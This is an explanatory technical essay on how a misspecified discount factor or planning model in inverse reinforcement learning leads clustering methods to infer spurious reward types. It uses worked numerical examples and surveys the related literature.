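# How misspecified discounting and planning biases create spurious reward types

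## How reward types are inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what people, animals or machines want from what they do. The analyst records a series of choices, assumes a rule by which wants lead to choices, and infers a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions that represents what the chooser wants. Some methods use the behaviour of many people to sort them into reward types, groups whose members share one inferred reward function. For instance, a navigation company might find one type of driver who cares mostly about speed and another who will drive a few minutes longer to take a flat road.

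The accuracy of the sorting depends on the assumed decision rule. People differ in how steeply they discount the future, how far ahead they look and what they believe about the world, but the usual methods apply a single rule to everybody. As a result, two people who want the same things can be assigned different types. These types are spurious, and acting on them can do harm. For example, someone who plans badly may want help with planning, but may not get it if their mistakes are treated as values to be respected.

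### From wants to choices

IRL describes the chooser's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Each step of delay multiplies the present value of a reward by γ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now.

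Take a person with a dirty kitchen at the end of the evening, and some invented numbers. Washing up costs 2 units of reward at once, and waking to a clean kitchen is worth 3. Leaving the dishes costs nothing and brings nothing, and the story ends in the morning. With γ = 0.9, washing up is worth −2 + 0.9 × 3 = 0.7, against 0 for leaving the dishes. In general the value of an action, Q(s, a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted value V of whatever state comes next, averaged over the possible next states:

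Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Someone who always took the best option would wash up every night. Real people do not, and a model that gives an unwashed plate zero probability fails the first time one appears. Analysts therefore assume softmax choice, under which people take better options more often but not always:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

The sum runs over every available action b, and σ is the noise level. At σ = 1 the person in the example washes up on 67% of evenings, and at σ = 0.2 on 97%. As σ grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Adding the same number to every Q value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between Q values matter.

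In problems longer than one evening, the value of tomorrow's state must also account for noisy choices tomorrow. The standard method is to set V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which behaves like a smoothed maximum over the actions. The discounting, foresight, beliefs about what leads to what, and noise make up the planning model, which is everything in this chain except the reward function.

### Running the rule backwards

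Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for the reward function r that makes the observed choices likely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes two basic obstacles. Several reward functions can produce the same behaviour, so even unlimited data may fail to single one out. The analyst must also supply a model of how reward leads to behaviour, and outside very narrow settings that model will always be somewhat wrong.

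Economists came to the same problem independently and call it dynamic discrete choice. They estimate people's per-period utility, their term for reward, from repeated choices among a limited set of options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they use the same softmax equations, including the smoothed maximum.

The models justify their equations differently. In the economists' version, people make no mistakes but respond to passing circumstances that the analyst cannot see, such as a headache on washing-up night. If these hidden shocks follow an extreme value distribution, the softmax formula gives exactly the share of evenings on which a perfectly rational person washes up. In maximum causal entropy IRL, the analyst looks for the most random behaviour that still matches the demonstrators' averages on a set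 of measured features, and gets the same formula. Bayesian IRL, from which the clustering methods below descend, is slightly different. It applies the softmax formula to values calculated as if all later choices were perfect, so the randomness counts as error.

Economists mostly want to predict what people would do under a policy nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated Danish households' car preferences to predict the effects of a lower tax on new cars. Machine-learning researchers more often want a reward function to train or steer a system. Google, for example, fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

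Because the equations are the same, economists' proofs about the limits of choice data also apply to IRL. Both economists and researchers who sort people into reward types often treat the discount factor as known in advance.

### Why analysts pool many demonstrators

A demonstrator is a person or agent whose choices the analyst observes to infer its preferences. With enough data, the analyst could fit a separate reward function to each demonstrator and compare the results, but there is usually too little. A single trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of states and actions, may cover only a small part of the environment and leave most of the reward function undetermined. Fitting one reward function to everyone also fails, because the average of two opposed preferences may describe nobody.

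*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method that clusters trajectories by the reward function that best explains them. For example, a driver may want to reach the shops safely one day and be late for a meeting on another. The method alternates between estimating the probability that each trajectory belongs to each cluster and refitting each cluster's reward function, giving more weight to the trajectories that are more likely to belong to it. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters beforehand.

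In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim removed the need to specify the number of groups in advance by using a Dirichlet process mixture, a clustering model that infers this number from the data. They also argued against inferring a reward function from each trajectory separately and then clustering the results, because the individual estimates would be unreliable when data are sparse.

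Both methods assign types to trajectories rather than to people. Choi and Kim assume that a reward function stays fixed within a trajectory, and their model has no information about who produced each trajectory, so the same person can appear in two types.

Mixed demonstrators are common outside the laboratory. Arora, Banerjee and Doshi (2020) visited a shed where workers regularly used two techniques to remove blemished onions from a processing line. The workers sometimes picked up an onion and inspected it, and sometimes rolled the onions in place to expose more of the surface, which is faster but less accurate. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* models the two techniques, in a robot simulation, as the products of two reward functions.

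### The Dirichlet process mixture, step by step

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) describes an implementation built on Choi and Kim's framework. In this implementation, a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the vector of features and w is the vector of weights. A reward type is one weight vector w together with the trajectories assigned to it.

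The model needs a prior, an expectation about clusters before it meets any behaviour. Weight vectors come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Cluster membership follows a rule by which large clusters tend to grow: a trajectory joins an existing cluster with odds proportional to the number of trajectories already there, or opens a new one with odds proportional to a number α, the concentration parameter. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the resulting probabilities. With M trajectories in all, and M_k of the others in cluster k, they are

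M_k / (M − 1 + α) for joining cluster k, and α / (M − 1 + α) for opening a new cluster.

Suppose 20 trajectories are in two clusters of ten, and α is 5. When one trajectory is removed and reassigned, its prior probability is 9/24 of returning to its old cluster, 10/24 of joining the other and 5/24 of starting a new one. Under the prior alone, the expected number of clusters among 20 trajectories is between eight and nine, so any reduction has to come from the behavioural data.

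Behaviour affects the grouping through the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole trajectory under a cluster's weights. This is the product of the softmax probabilities of every action taken. For each cluster, the sampler, the program that explores possible groupings, multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood. For a possible new cluster, it first draws a weight vector from the prior. The sampler then picks a cluster at random according to the resulting odds. Choi and Kim's version achieves the same result by proposing a cluster from the prior odds alone and then deciding whether to accept the move. It always accepts if the trajectory fits better in the proposed cluster, and otherwise accepts with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.

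Small differences in fit compound quickly when action probabilities are multiplied over many steps. If one weight vector gives each observed action a probability of 0.5 and another gives each 0.4, the full sequence is about 87 times more likely under the first after 20 steps. Prior odds of two to one in favour of an established cluster would do little to offset that ratio.

Once every trajectory is assigned to a cluster, the sampler updates the rewards. It changes each cluster's weights by a small random amount, then scores the old and new weights by multiplying their prior probability by the likelihood of all the trajectories in the cluster. The new weights replace the old ones if they score higher. If they score lower, they are still accepted with a probability equal to the ratio of the new score to the old, which keeps the sampler from getting stuck too early. Choi and Kim speed this step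 up by shifting the random changes in the direction that improves the score. Katupilla and Lakshminath run 500 sweeps, each a round of assignments and reward updates, and treat the first 100 as a warm-up.

Every likelihood in this procedure depends on a solved planning problem, because the sampler needs Q values to compute the probability of an action. Katupilla and Lakshminath use one discount factor, 0.95, and one noise setting, an inverse temperature of 5 (equivalent to σ = 0.2), for every demonstrator in every cluster. If a demonstrator is more impatient than a discount factor of 0.95 implies, the sampler can fit the behaviour only by changing reward weights or opening another cluster.

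### What the method recovers when demonstrators plan alike

Katupilla and Lakshminath tested the sampler on a 10 by 10 grid scattered with coloured objects. Each cell's features record the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. Ten 20-step trajectories came from a type that seeks red and avoids blue, and ten from a type that seeks blue and avoids red. The types differed only in their reward weights.

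The sampler settled on two clusters after about 250 sweeps, and by the end it had assigned all 20 trajectories to the correct cluster. Its adjusted Rand index was 1.000. This index measures agreement with the true grouping, and random assignment scores about 0. The test was easier than it sounds because the grid turned out to contain no blue objects, so the sampler only had to separate demonstrators who approach red from those who avoid it.

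Katupilla and Lakshminath recovered the rewards much less accurately than the grouping, so a correct grouping does not guarantee correct rewards. After they scaled the weight vectors to length one, the distance between the true and recovered vectors averaged 1.355. Two vectors of that length at right angles are about 1.41 apart, so by this measure the recovered weights pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the true ones. This is hard to reconcile with Katupilla and Lakshminath's description of the red and blue weights as accurately recovered.

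The index fell to 0.58 with 30 trajectories and a third type, which seeks black objects. Katupilla and Lakshminath then searched 20 random grids for one that contained red, blue and black objects together. They found only one, and the index on it was 0.48. They report that the sampler identified three clusters in all runs, though on the second grid it kept three only between sweeps 150 and 250 and repeatedly merged two of them. They attribute this to overlapping behaviour, since demonstrators who wanted different things walked similar paths. The sampler's only data are the paths, so it cannot separate rewards that lead to similar paths on a given grid.

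The number of clusters also depended on settings unrelated to the demonstrators. In runs of 300 sweeps on the two-type problem, all from a single random seed, the sampler found three clusters when α was 1, 3 or 5 and four when α was 7 or 10. At α = 5, it reached the correct two only in the longer run.

Choi and Kim's own tests went better on the whole. On a simulated motorway with three driving styles, the method found between 3.1 and 3.3 clusters on average, depending on the prior. On the video game Mario Bros, with three trajectories from each of four players, it found five. It grouped one run by a player who collects coins with the expert player's runs. It also split the three runs by a player who hunts enemies across two clusters. The rewards for both clusters strongly favoured kills, but their weights on collecting coins were −1.00 and −0.42. Three runs are too few to read much into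 that difference.

### What makes a reward type spurious

Two reward functions can look different on paper and still describe the same wants, or at least wants that no choice could ever tell apart. The main case is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and change the reward to

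r₂(s, a, s′) = r₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person gains a bonus Φ, discounted by one step, on entering a state and loses Φ on leaving it. Along any path these terms cancel, except for −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on the person's actions. All the Q values in a state therefore shift by the same amount, and softmax choice does not change.

In the kitchen example, if Φ is 1 for the clean kitchen in the morning and 0 elsewhere, the reward for washing up changes from −2 to −1.1 and the reward for the clean kitchen changes from 3 to 2. The value of washing up is still −1.1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.7. An analyst who found one cluster with the original rewards and another with the new ones would have counted the same type twice. The two sets of rewards are equivalent only at the discount factor used in the formula, which is 0.9 here. At γ = 0.6, the value of washing up is −0.2 with the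 original rewards and 0.1 with the new ones.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change the behaviour of someone who always takes the best option. Under softmax choice at a fixed noise level σ, it does, because larger rewards make choices more consistent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proved that softmax behaviour at a known noise level determines the reward function, including its scale, up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keep its expected value the same. But doubling σ has exactly the same effect on choices as halving every reward. If the analyst assumes one noise level for everyone, a more erratic demonstrator will seem to have the same preferences in a weaker form. Two clusters whose weights differ only by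 a positive factor may therefore reflect differences in how consistently people choose, and they are no evidence that people want different things.

The apparent reward is the reward function that reproduces a demonstrator's behaviour under the analyst's planning model. A reward type is spurious if its members have the same true reward function as the members of another type, the apparent rewards of the two types differ by more than potential shaping and scale, and the split would disappear if the analyst used the correct planning model for each demonstrator.

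The last condition rules out surplus clusters that come from short runs, too little data or a high concentration parameter, like the extra ones in Katupilla and Lakshminath's 300-sweep runs. It also rules out software faults. When Katupilla and Lakshminath ran the sampler across 16 parallel processes, the number of clusters rose to between 16 and 18, because the merging step treated slightly different copies of one weight vector as separate types. Longer runs, more data or better code can fix these errors, but they don't help when the planning model is wrong.

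Suppose the person in the kitchen has a flatmate with the same tastes, 2 for the chore and 3 for the clean kitchen, but a discount factor of 0.6. An analyst who assumes 0.9 for both can match the flatmate's behaviour by raising the flatmate's dislike of washing up to 2.9. The analyst then infers a type of person who hates washing up, when the flatmate is only more impatient. The same ambiguity arises in a real workplace with the onion sorters. A worker who rolls the onions may care more about speed than about catching every blemish, or may care about blemishes as much as anyone and believe that rolling catches them just as well. Arora and colleagues assigned rolling its own reward function, which would be right in the first case and spurious in the second.

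## How a planning difference turns into a reward difference

The impatient flatmate who seemed to hate washing up is one example of a general rule. An analyst who assumes the wrong planning model can still match a person's choices by fitting a reward function that compensates for the mistake. A short calculation shows how this changes the inferred reward.

### What choices reveal

Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

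σ log P(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is again the smoothed maximum of the Q values. With unlimited data and a known noise level, the analyst knows everything on the left. The choices therefore reveal all the Q values in a state up to one unknown constant, V(s), which is the same for every action there.

The analyst still has to divide each Q value into reward now and value later. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every way of doing this. Choose any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function both reproduces the observed choices and gives the states those values:

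r̂(s, a) = σ log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ̂ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Let γ̂ be the discount factor the analyst assumes and p the analyst's model of how actions lead from one state to the next. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The choice probabilities fix n(k − 1) of them, which leaves one free number, v(s), for each state s. Changing v changes the reward only by potential shaping at γ̂, so all the solutions count as the same apparent reward.

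The most convenient choice of v is the demonstrator's own V. The logarithm then drops out:

r̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ̂ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

This formula does not depend on how the demonstrator arrived at the Q values, which could come from steep discounting, a short horizon or a false belief. As long as the demonstrator chooses by softmax, with the same probabilities on every visit to a state, some reward function reproduces the behaviour perfectly under the analyst's model.

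A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the planning model is right. In the extreme case, v is zero everywhere and the reward for an action is proportional to the logarithm of its probability. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward as the simplest member of the set. Using it in effect assumes that people like each action to the extent that they tend to choose it, and it fits equally well at every discount factor.

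### The extra term

Suppose that the analyst's only error is the discount factor. The demonstrator's Q values are r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), so the apparent reward is

r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ − γ̂) Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The extra term is the error in the discount factor multiplied by the value of what comes next. For the flatmate, γ − γ̂ is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 and the clean kitchen is worth 3, so the apparent reward for washing up is −2 + (−0.3 × 3) = −2.9. When the analyst overestimates someone's patience, every action with a good future looks less rewarding than it is. Underestimating it has the opposite effect.

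A false belief has a similar effect. If the demonstrator expects outcomes with probabilities q while the analyst uses p, and they agree on the discount factor, the extra term is γ times the difference between the expected value under q and the expected value under p. For example, an onion sorter who overestimates how well rolling works would appear to like rolling.

The extra term is generally more than potential shaping, which would be harmless because it never changes the choices that a model with discount factor γ̂ predicts. At γ̂, the apparent reward r̂ predicts what the demonstrator does, while the true reward r predicts what someone with the same wants and a discount factor of γ̂ would do. The two rewards can differ by shaping alone only if these two people would behave identically. So any difference in discounting that affects behaviour becomes a difference in apparent reward that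 shaping cannot remove.

Environments where discounting has no effect are unusual. Cao and colleagues define a condition called value-distinguishing, which holds when actions have sufficiently varied effects on what happens next. Their definition implies that the true reward can then fit the choices at a wrong discount factor only if every state is worth the same to the demonstrator, so that the future gives no reason to prefer one action to another.

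Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion using a less demanding standard, which requires only that the same behaviour be best under the inferred reward and the true one. They proved that no method with a wrong discount factor can guarantee this if its behavioural model ignores potential shaping, as all the standard models do. The only exception is when actions have no influence on the next state. The theorem doesn't establish how large the effect is, and they expect a small error in the discount factor to produce a reward that leads to similar behaviour.

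They also mention an exception, arguing that the discount factor does not affect which behaviour is best if only a single transition carries reward. That is true when every move has a certain outcome, but it can fail when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of reaching the reward after one step and another reaches it for certain after three. With γ = 0.95 the certain route is better (0.86 against 0.48 per unit of reward), but with γ = 0.6 the risky one is better (0.30 against 0.22).

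### Two goals, two discount factors

The following example uses invented numbers. Two demonstrators, A and B, each choose at the start between a reward of 1 that is one step away and a reward of 3 that is four steps away, then wait for the one they chose. They value the rewards identically and have the same noise level, σ = 0.5, but A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.6.

For A, the near reward is worth 0.95 at the moment of choice and the far one is worth 3 × 0.95⁴ = 2.44. Dividing the difference of 1.49 by σ and applying the softmax formula shows that A takes the far reward about 95% of the time. For B, the near reward is worth 0.6 and the far one is worth 3 × 0.6⁴ = 0.39, so B takes the far reward about 40% of the time.

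An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 for both has to explain B's choices by changing a reward. If the near reward stays at 1, the far reward x must satisfy 0.95⁴x − 0.95 = −0.21, which gives x = 0.91.

| | True discount factor | Near reward, discounted | Far reward, discounted | Takes far reward | Far reward inferred at γ̂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.44 | 95% | 3.00 |
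| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 40% | 0.91 |

The analyst concludes that B hardly cares about the far reward, which B actually values at 3. An assistant built on this inference might stop offering B that reward, even if it could easily shorten the wait.

The figure of 0.91 depends on holding the near reward at 1. If the analyst instead holds the far reward at 3, the near one comes out at 2.79, and B appears to crave nearby rewards. The extra term gives another description, which leaves both rewards at their true values but adds a penalty of 0.35 for setting off towards the near reward and penalties of 0.23, 0.38, 0.63 and 1.05 for the four moves towards the far one. B now seems to dislike waiting, and to dislike it more as the reward gets closer. Potential shaping at 0.95 converts any of these descriptions into any other. They all match B's choices exactly, but each attributes to B a desire that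 B does not have.

### Counting the evidence for two types

Whether a clustering method separates A from B depends on how much data it has. Suppose there are ten demonstrators like A and ten like B. If the method puts everyone in one type, its best prediction is that each person takes the far reward 67% of the time, which corresponds to a far reward of 1.61. With two types, it can predict 95% for one group and 40% for the other.

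Statisticians measure the improvement in nats, units of log-likelihood. A gain of one nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. Adding the second type gains an average of 0.24 nats for each choice by an A and 0.16 for each choice by a B, or about 0.2 overall. If each of the 20 demonstrators makes 20 choices, the total gain is about 80 nats, and the data are more than 10³⁴ times as probable with two types as with one.

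The Dirichlet process prior penalizes the split, but far too weakly. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) gives the prior probability of any particular grouping. By its formula, one cluster of 20 is 19!/(α × 9! × 9!) times more probable than a specified division into two tens. At α = 1 this ratio is about 924,000, a penalty of 13.7 nats. At α = 5, which Katupilla and Lakshminath used for their main run, the penalty is 12.1 nats. The prior on the second reward value typically adds a few more. With 20 demonstrators, each extra choice per person adds about 4 nats of evidence for the split, so the evidence would exceed the combined penalty after about five choices each.

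The clustering correctly separates two groups that behave differently, but it is a mistake to describe that difference as a difference in what they want.

Collecting more data makes this mistake more likely. Suppose B's discount factor were 0.9 instead of 0.6. B would then take the far reward 89% of the time, and the analyst would infer a value of 2.48 for it. Adding a second type would gain about 0.006 nats per choice, and 20 demonstrators would need well over a hundred choices each before the total gain outweighed the penalties. So a small study would correctly report one type, but a larger study of the same people would report two.

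At the other extreme, one choice per person cannot reveal a mixture, however many people take part. If half the population resembles A and half resembles B, a person picked at random takes the far reward with probability 0.67. A population with a single type and a far reward of 1.61 would produce the same data. Two choices per person can distinguish these populations, because 72% of people in the mixed population would choose the same way both times, against 56% in the single-type population.

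Because the methods sort trajectories rather than people, the results also depend on how the analyst divides the records. The methods can identify a person as a B from 20 choices entered as one trajectory, but not from the same choices entered as 20 separate trajectories.

### One person in two types

A wrong planning model can also make one person appear to have different rewards in different tasks. Suppose the far reward is sometimes two steps away from B instead of four. The analyst would infer a value of 1.58 from the shorter task and 0.91 from the longer one. No single reward value fits both, so B's trajectories may end up in two types.

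If everyone has a discount factor of 0.6 and faces the same task, the analyst finds one type with the wrong reward. But if the same people face tasks with different delays, the analyst finds separate types for the different tasks. When each person mostly faces one kind of task, this will look like a difference between people. For instance, residents who live far from a clinic might seem to care less about their health than those who live next door.

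Like the earlier methods, *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (2017) sorts demonstrations instead of people, which allows both kinds of split. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) divides more finely, grouping the states in a demonstrator's record and giving each group its own subgoal. With such a method, a planning error could appear as a change of purpose halfway through a task.

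Splits within a person are easier to notice if the records include names, because the same name appears in two types. These splits are not always errors, since a person's goals can change, as with the driver in Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' example, who wants different things on a shopping trip and on the way to a meeting.

### When the number of types keeps growing

In the two-goal example, the analyst infers only two reward types, because a far reward of 0.91 reproduces B's behaviour exactly. The problem is worse when no reward function the analyst allows can reproduce the behaviour. This can happen when the same reward value must apply at several delays, or when the reward must be a weighted sum of a few features.

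Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) studied the general form of this problem in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*. In a mixture model, each component is a probability distribution that describes the members of one cluster. In reward clustering, a component would be the distribution of trajectories that one reward function produces under the assumed planning model. Cai and colleagues put a prior on the number of components and asked what happens when the real clusters differ slightly in shape from the assumed ones.

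They proved that as the data grow without limit, the posterior probability of any particular number of components, including the true one, falls to zero. This happens because the model has to match the real distribution more closely as data accumulate. A fixed number of components with the wrong shape can match it only up to a point, so the model keeps adding more.

The theorem requires that the real distribution not be a finite mixture of the assumed components, but that such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely. The prior must give some weight to these close approximations. Similar parameters must produce similar components, and different sets of components and weights must produce different mixtures. The components must also become either completely flat or infinitely peaked as their parameters approach extreme values. Normal distributions with unknown means and variances meet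 the conditions on components.

Cai and colleagues illustrated the result with gene-expression data, which biologists use to sort cells into types. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to measurements from 3,008 cells of mouse cortex and hippocampus. With 100 cells, the estimated number of types matched the accepted number, but it rose above that as they added cells. In a set of 203 human lung tissue samples, the smallest subsets also gave the accepted number and larger ones gave more.

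At each sample size, the model's estimate seemed to have little uncertainty, so a researcher with only one dataset would have had no warning of a problem. In simulations, replacing just 1% of the data with draws from a differently shaped distribution made the estimated number of components drift upwards. Capping that number does not solve the problem, because the estimate then typically settles at the cap.

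The theorem does not transfer directly to reward types. It covers finite mixtures with a prior on the number of components, and Cai and colleagues only conjecture that it holds for the Dirichlet process mixtures that Choi and Kim use. Also, a record of 20 choices between two options can take only finitely many forms, so different mixtures can produce exactly the same distribution of records, which violates one of the theorem's conditions. The theorem gives a reason to expect the number of reward types to rise with the amount of data when the planning model is wrong, but it does not prove that this will happen.

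Dirichlet process mixtures can also find too many clusters even when every assumption about the components is correct. Miller and Harrison drew 250 points from three normal distributions and found that typical groupings from a Dirichlet process mixture contained tiny extra clusters besides the three real ones. They had already proved that the estimated number of clusters typically does not converge to the true number of components.

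These extra clusters matter much less than you would expect from their number. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) proves that the number of clusters grows with the logarithm of the sample size, at least when the concentration parameter α is large enough. Going from a thousand observations to a million would roughly double the number of clusters. The share of observations outside the real clusters shrinks towards zero, almost as fast as one over the square root of the sample size. The proof assumes that all components have the same, correctly specified shape and differ only in location.

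*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) compared the two problems in samples of ordinary size. When the components had the right shape, Dirichlet process mixtures overcounted them only slightly, and a good method of summarising the sampler's output could often correct the error. When the components had the wrong shape, both kinds of mixture could overcount considerably, although the results were often still interpretable.

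The size of a cluster is therefore a useful clue to its origin. A reward type that contains 1% of the demonstrators may be a by-product of the Dirichlet process. The type that contains B and the nine people like B makes up half the population, and its share will not shrink as data accumulate.

Some analysts instead choose the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), whose penalty for each extra parameter is half the natural logarithm of the sample size. In the two-goal example, a second type adds two parameters, a reward value and a population share. With 400 choices, their combined penalty is about 6 nats, even less than the Dirichlet process penalty. Celeux, Frühwirth-Schnatter and Robert (2018) report in *Model Selection for Mixture Models* that BIC has a marked tendency to choose too many components on real data, sometimes the highest number considered. Its penalty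 depends on the data only through the sample size, so it does not correct for components of the wrong shape.

### The missing simulation

A researcher could directly test whether planning differences create spurious reward types with a simple simulation. The researcher would give simulated demonstrators one reward function and several discount factors, run a clustering method that assumes a single discount factor, and count the types it finds. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the claim rests on the derivation above, worked examples, and related experiments that do not include clustering.

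Two of these experiments vary how the demonstrators plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) simulates demonstrators who are short-sighted, present-biased, overconfident or underconfident, and measures how much reward an agent collects by planning with the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) measures how accurately the analyst can recover the reward from trajectories of 3, 15 or 30 steps. Both measure errors in the reward, the first half of the mechanism, but neither checks whether those errors would sort people into separate types.

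The closest experiment is by Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024). In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, they gave several simulated experts the same reward function but different discount factors. One of their three environments resembles the two-goal example, with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. They then tried combinations of discount factors on a fine grid and checked whether a single reward function could reproduce all the experts' behaviour under each combination.

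With three experts, only the true discount factors allowed a shared reward function that explained every expert's behaviour, so an analyst who assumed any other combination would know that something was wrong. With two experts in the simplest environment, every combination on the grid allowed a shared reward function, but about 40% of these functions did badly on new tasks.

The warning in the three-expert case depends on requiring all the experts to share one reward function, which a clustering method doesn't do. Cao and colleagues proved that, at any discount factor, a flexible enough reward function can fit any one expert's behaviour. Given the same three experts and a single wrong discount factor, the method could therefore assign each expert a separate reward type and fit all the behaviour perfectly.

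## A wrong discount factor

Analysts who assume one discount factor for everybody rarely have much evidence for the value they pick. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that published estimates of how steeply people discount vary fairly widely. Even with exponential discounting, where the factor is the same at every step, a wrong value can lead an analyst to assign people who want the same things to different reward types, or to split one person's records between types.

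### One person at three distances

In the two-goal example, B values a near reward at 1 and a far reward at 3, and has a discount factor of 0.6. Suppose the near reward stays one step away, while the far one is two, four or six steps away depending on the task. An analyst who assumes 0.95 and holds the near reward at 1 needs a far reward x that reproduces the gap B sees between the two options. With the far reward k steps away, this means

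0.95ᵏ x − 0.95 = 3 × 0.6ᵏ − 0.6

so x = (3 × 0.6ᵏ + 0.35) / 0.95ᵏ.

| Steps to the far reward | A takes it | B takes it | Far reward inferred for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 72% | 1.58 |
| 4 | 95% | 40% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 92% | 28% | 0.67 |

B wants the far reward just as much in every row. For A, who has the same tastes and an actual discount factor of 0.95, the analyst infers 3.00 at every distance.

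As the distance grows, B's inferred value falls to a minimum of 0.60 at eight or nine steps, then climbs to 0.98 at 20 steps. At 20 steps the far reward is worth almost nothing to B, who still takes it 23% of the time because softmax choice is noisy and the near reward is worth only 0.6. The analyst thinks the near reward is worth 0.95 to B, and so concludes that B must see some value in the far one. Because the inferred value falls and then rises, simply scaling it up for distant goals would not correct the error.

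The number of types that a clustering method finds for B depends on the length of the records, even though B itself doesn't change. Suppose the method has 30 records, ten for each distance, and uses the Dirichlet process prior with α = 1. A single type fits best with a far reward of 1.11. Putting the two-step records in one type and the four-step and six-step records in another, with a shared value of about 0.8, improves the fit by about 0.045 nats per choice. The prior's penalty for this split is 19.1 nats. With ten choices per record the total gain is only 13 nats, so B stays in one type, but with 20 choices it is 27 nats and B is split into two. Separating the four-step and six-step records gains a further 0.0025 nats per choice and adds a penalty of 13.7 nats, so the method needs around 200 choices per record to find a third type.

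### When patience varies by degrees

Patience probably varies continuously across people rather than falling into two or three levels. If the far reward is four steps away and everyone values it at 3, people with discount factors of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 will appear to value it at 0.91, 1.19, 1.69 and 2.48, and people with discount factors between these will appear to have intermediate values. Such a population contains no groups, so a clustering method can only divide a continuous range into pieces.

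The number of groups the method can distinguish depends on the amount of data. These people take the far reward between 40% and 89% of the time. After 20 choices, the standard error of one person's rate is about 11 percentage points, which is enough to tell apart little more than the extremes. After 2,000 choices, it is about 1 point. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of choices, four times as many choices per person let the method distinguish roughly twice as many groups.

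Adding people has a more limited effect. The only useful number in a record of 20 choices on this task is the count of far choices, and a mixture of at most eleven rates can match the distribution of those counts exactly, however patience varies. More people improve the estimate of that distribution, but they never make a twelfth type necessary. Longer records raise this limit of eleven types.

The number of clusters grows here because the population isn't made up of a few kinds of individual, even though each individual can be fitted perfectly with some reward. In Cai and colleagues' theorem, it grows because the components have the wrong shape. A growing count doesn't prove that the discount factor is wrong, because the count would also grow if everyone were equally patient but differed by degrees in how much they wanted the far reward.

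### Experts with known discount factors

Differences in patience can help the analyst recover people's rewards if each person's discount factor is known. Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators with the same reward function and different, known discount factors can reveal that function up to an added constant, provided that actions have sufficiently varied effects. With a single demonstrator, one number per state remains undetermined. The second demonstrator acts on the same rewards but weights the future differently, which determines those numbers except for the constant.

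The two-goal example shows how. Call the near reward n and the far reward f, four steps away, and suppose the analyst knows that A's discount factor is 0.95 and B's is 0.6. Their choices give two equations:

0.95⁴ f − 0.95 n = 1.49 (from A)

0.6⁴ f − 0.6 n = −0.21 (from B)

The only solution is n = 1 and f = 3, the true values. One reward function now explains both people, and the spurious type disappears.

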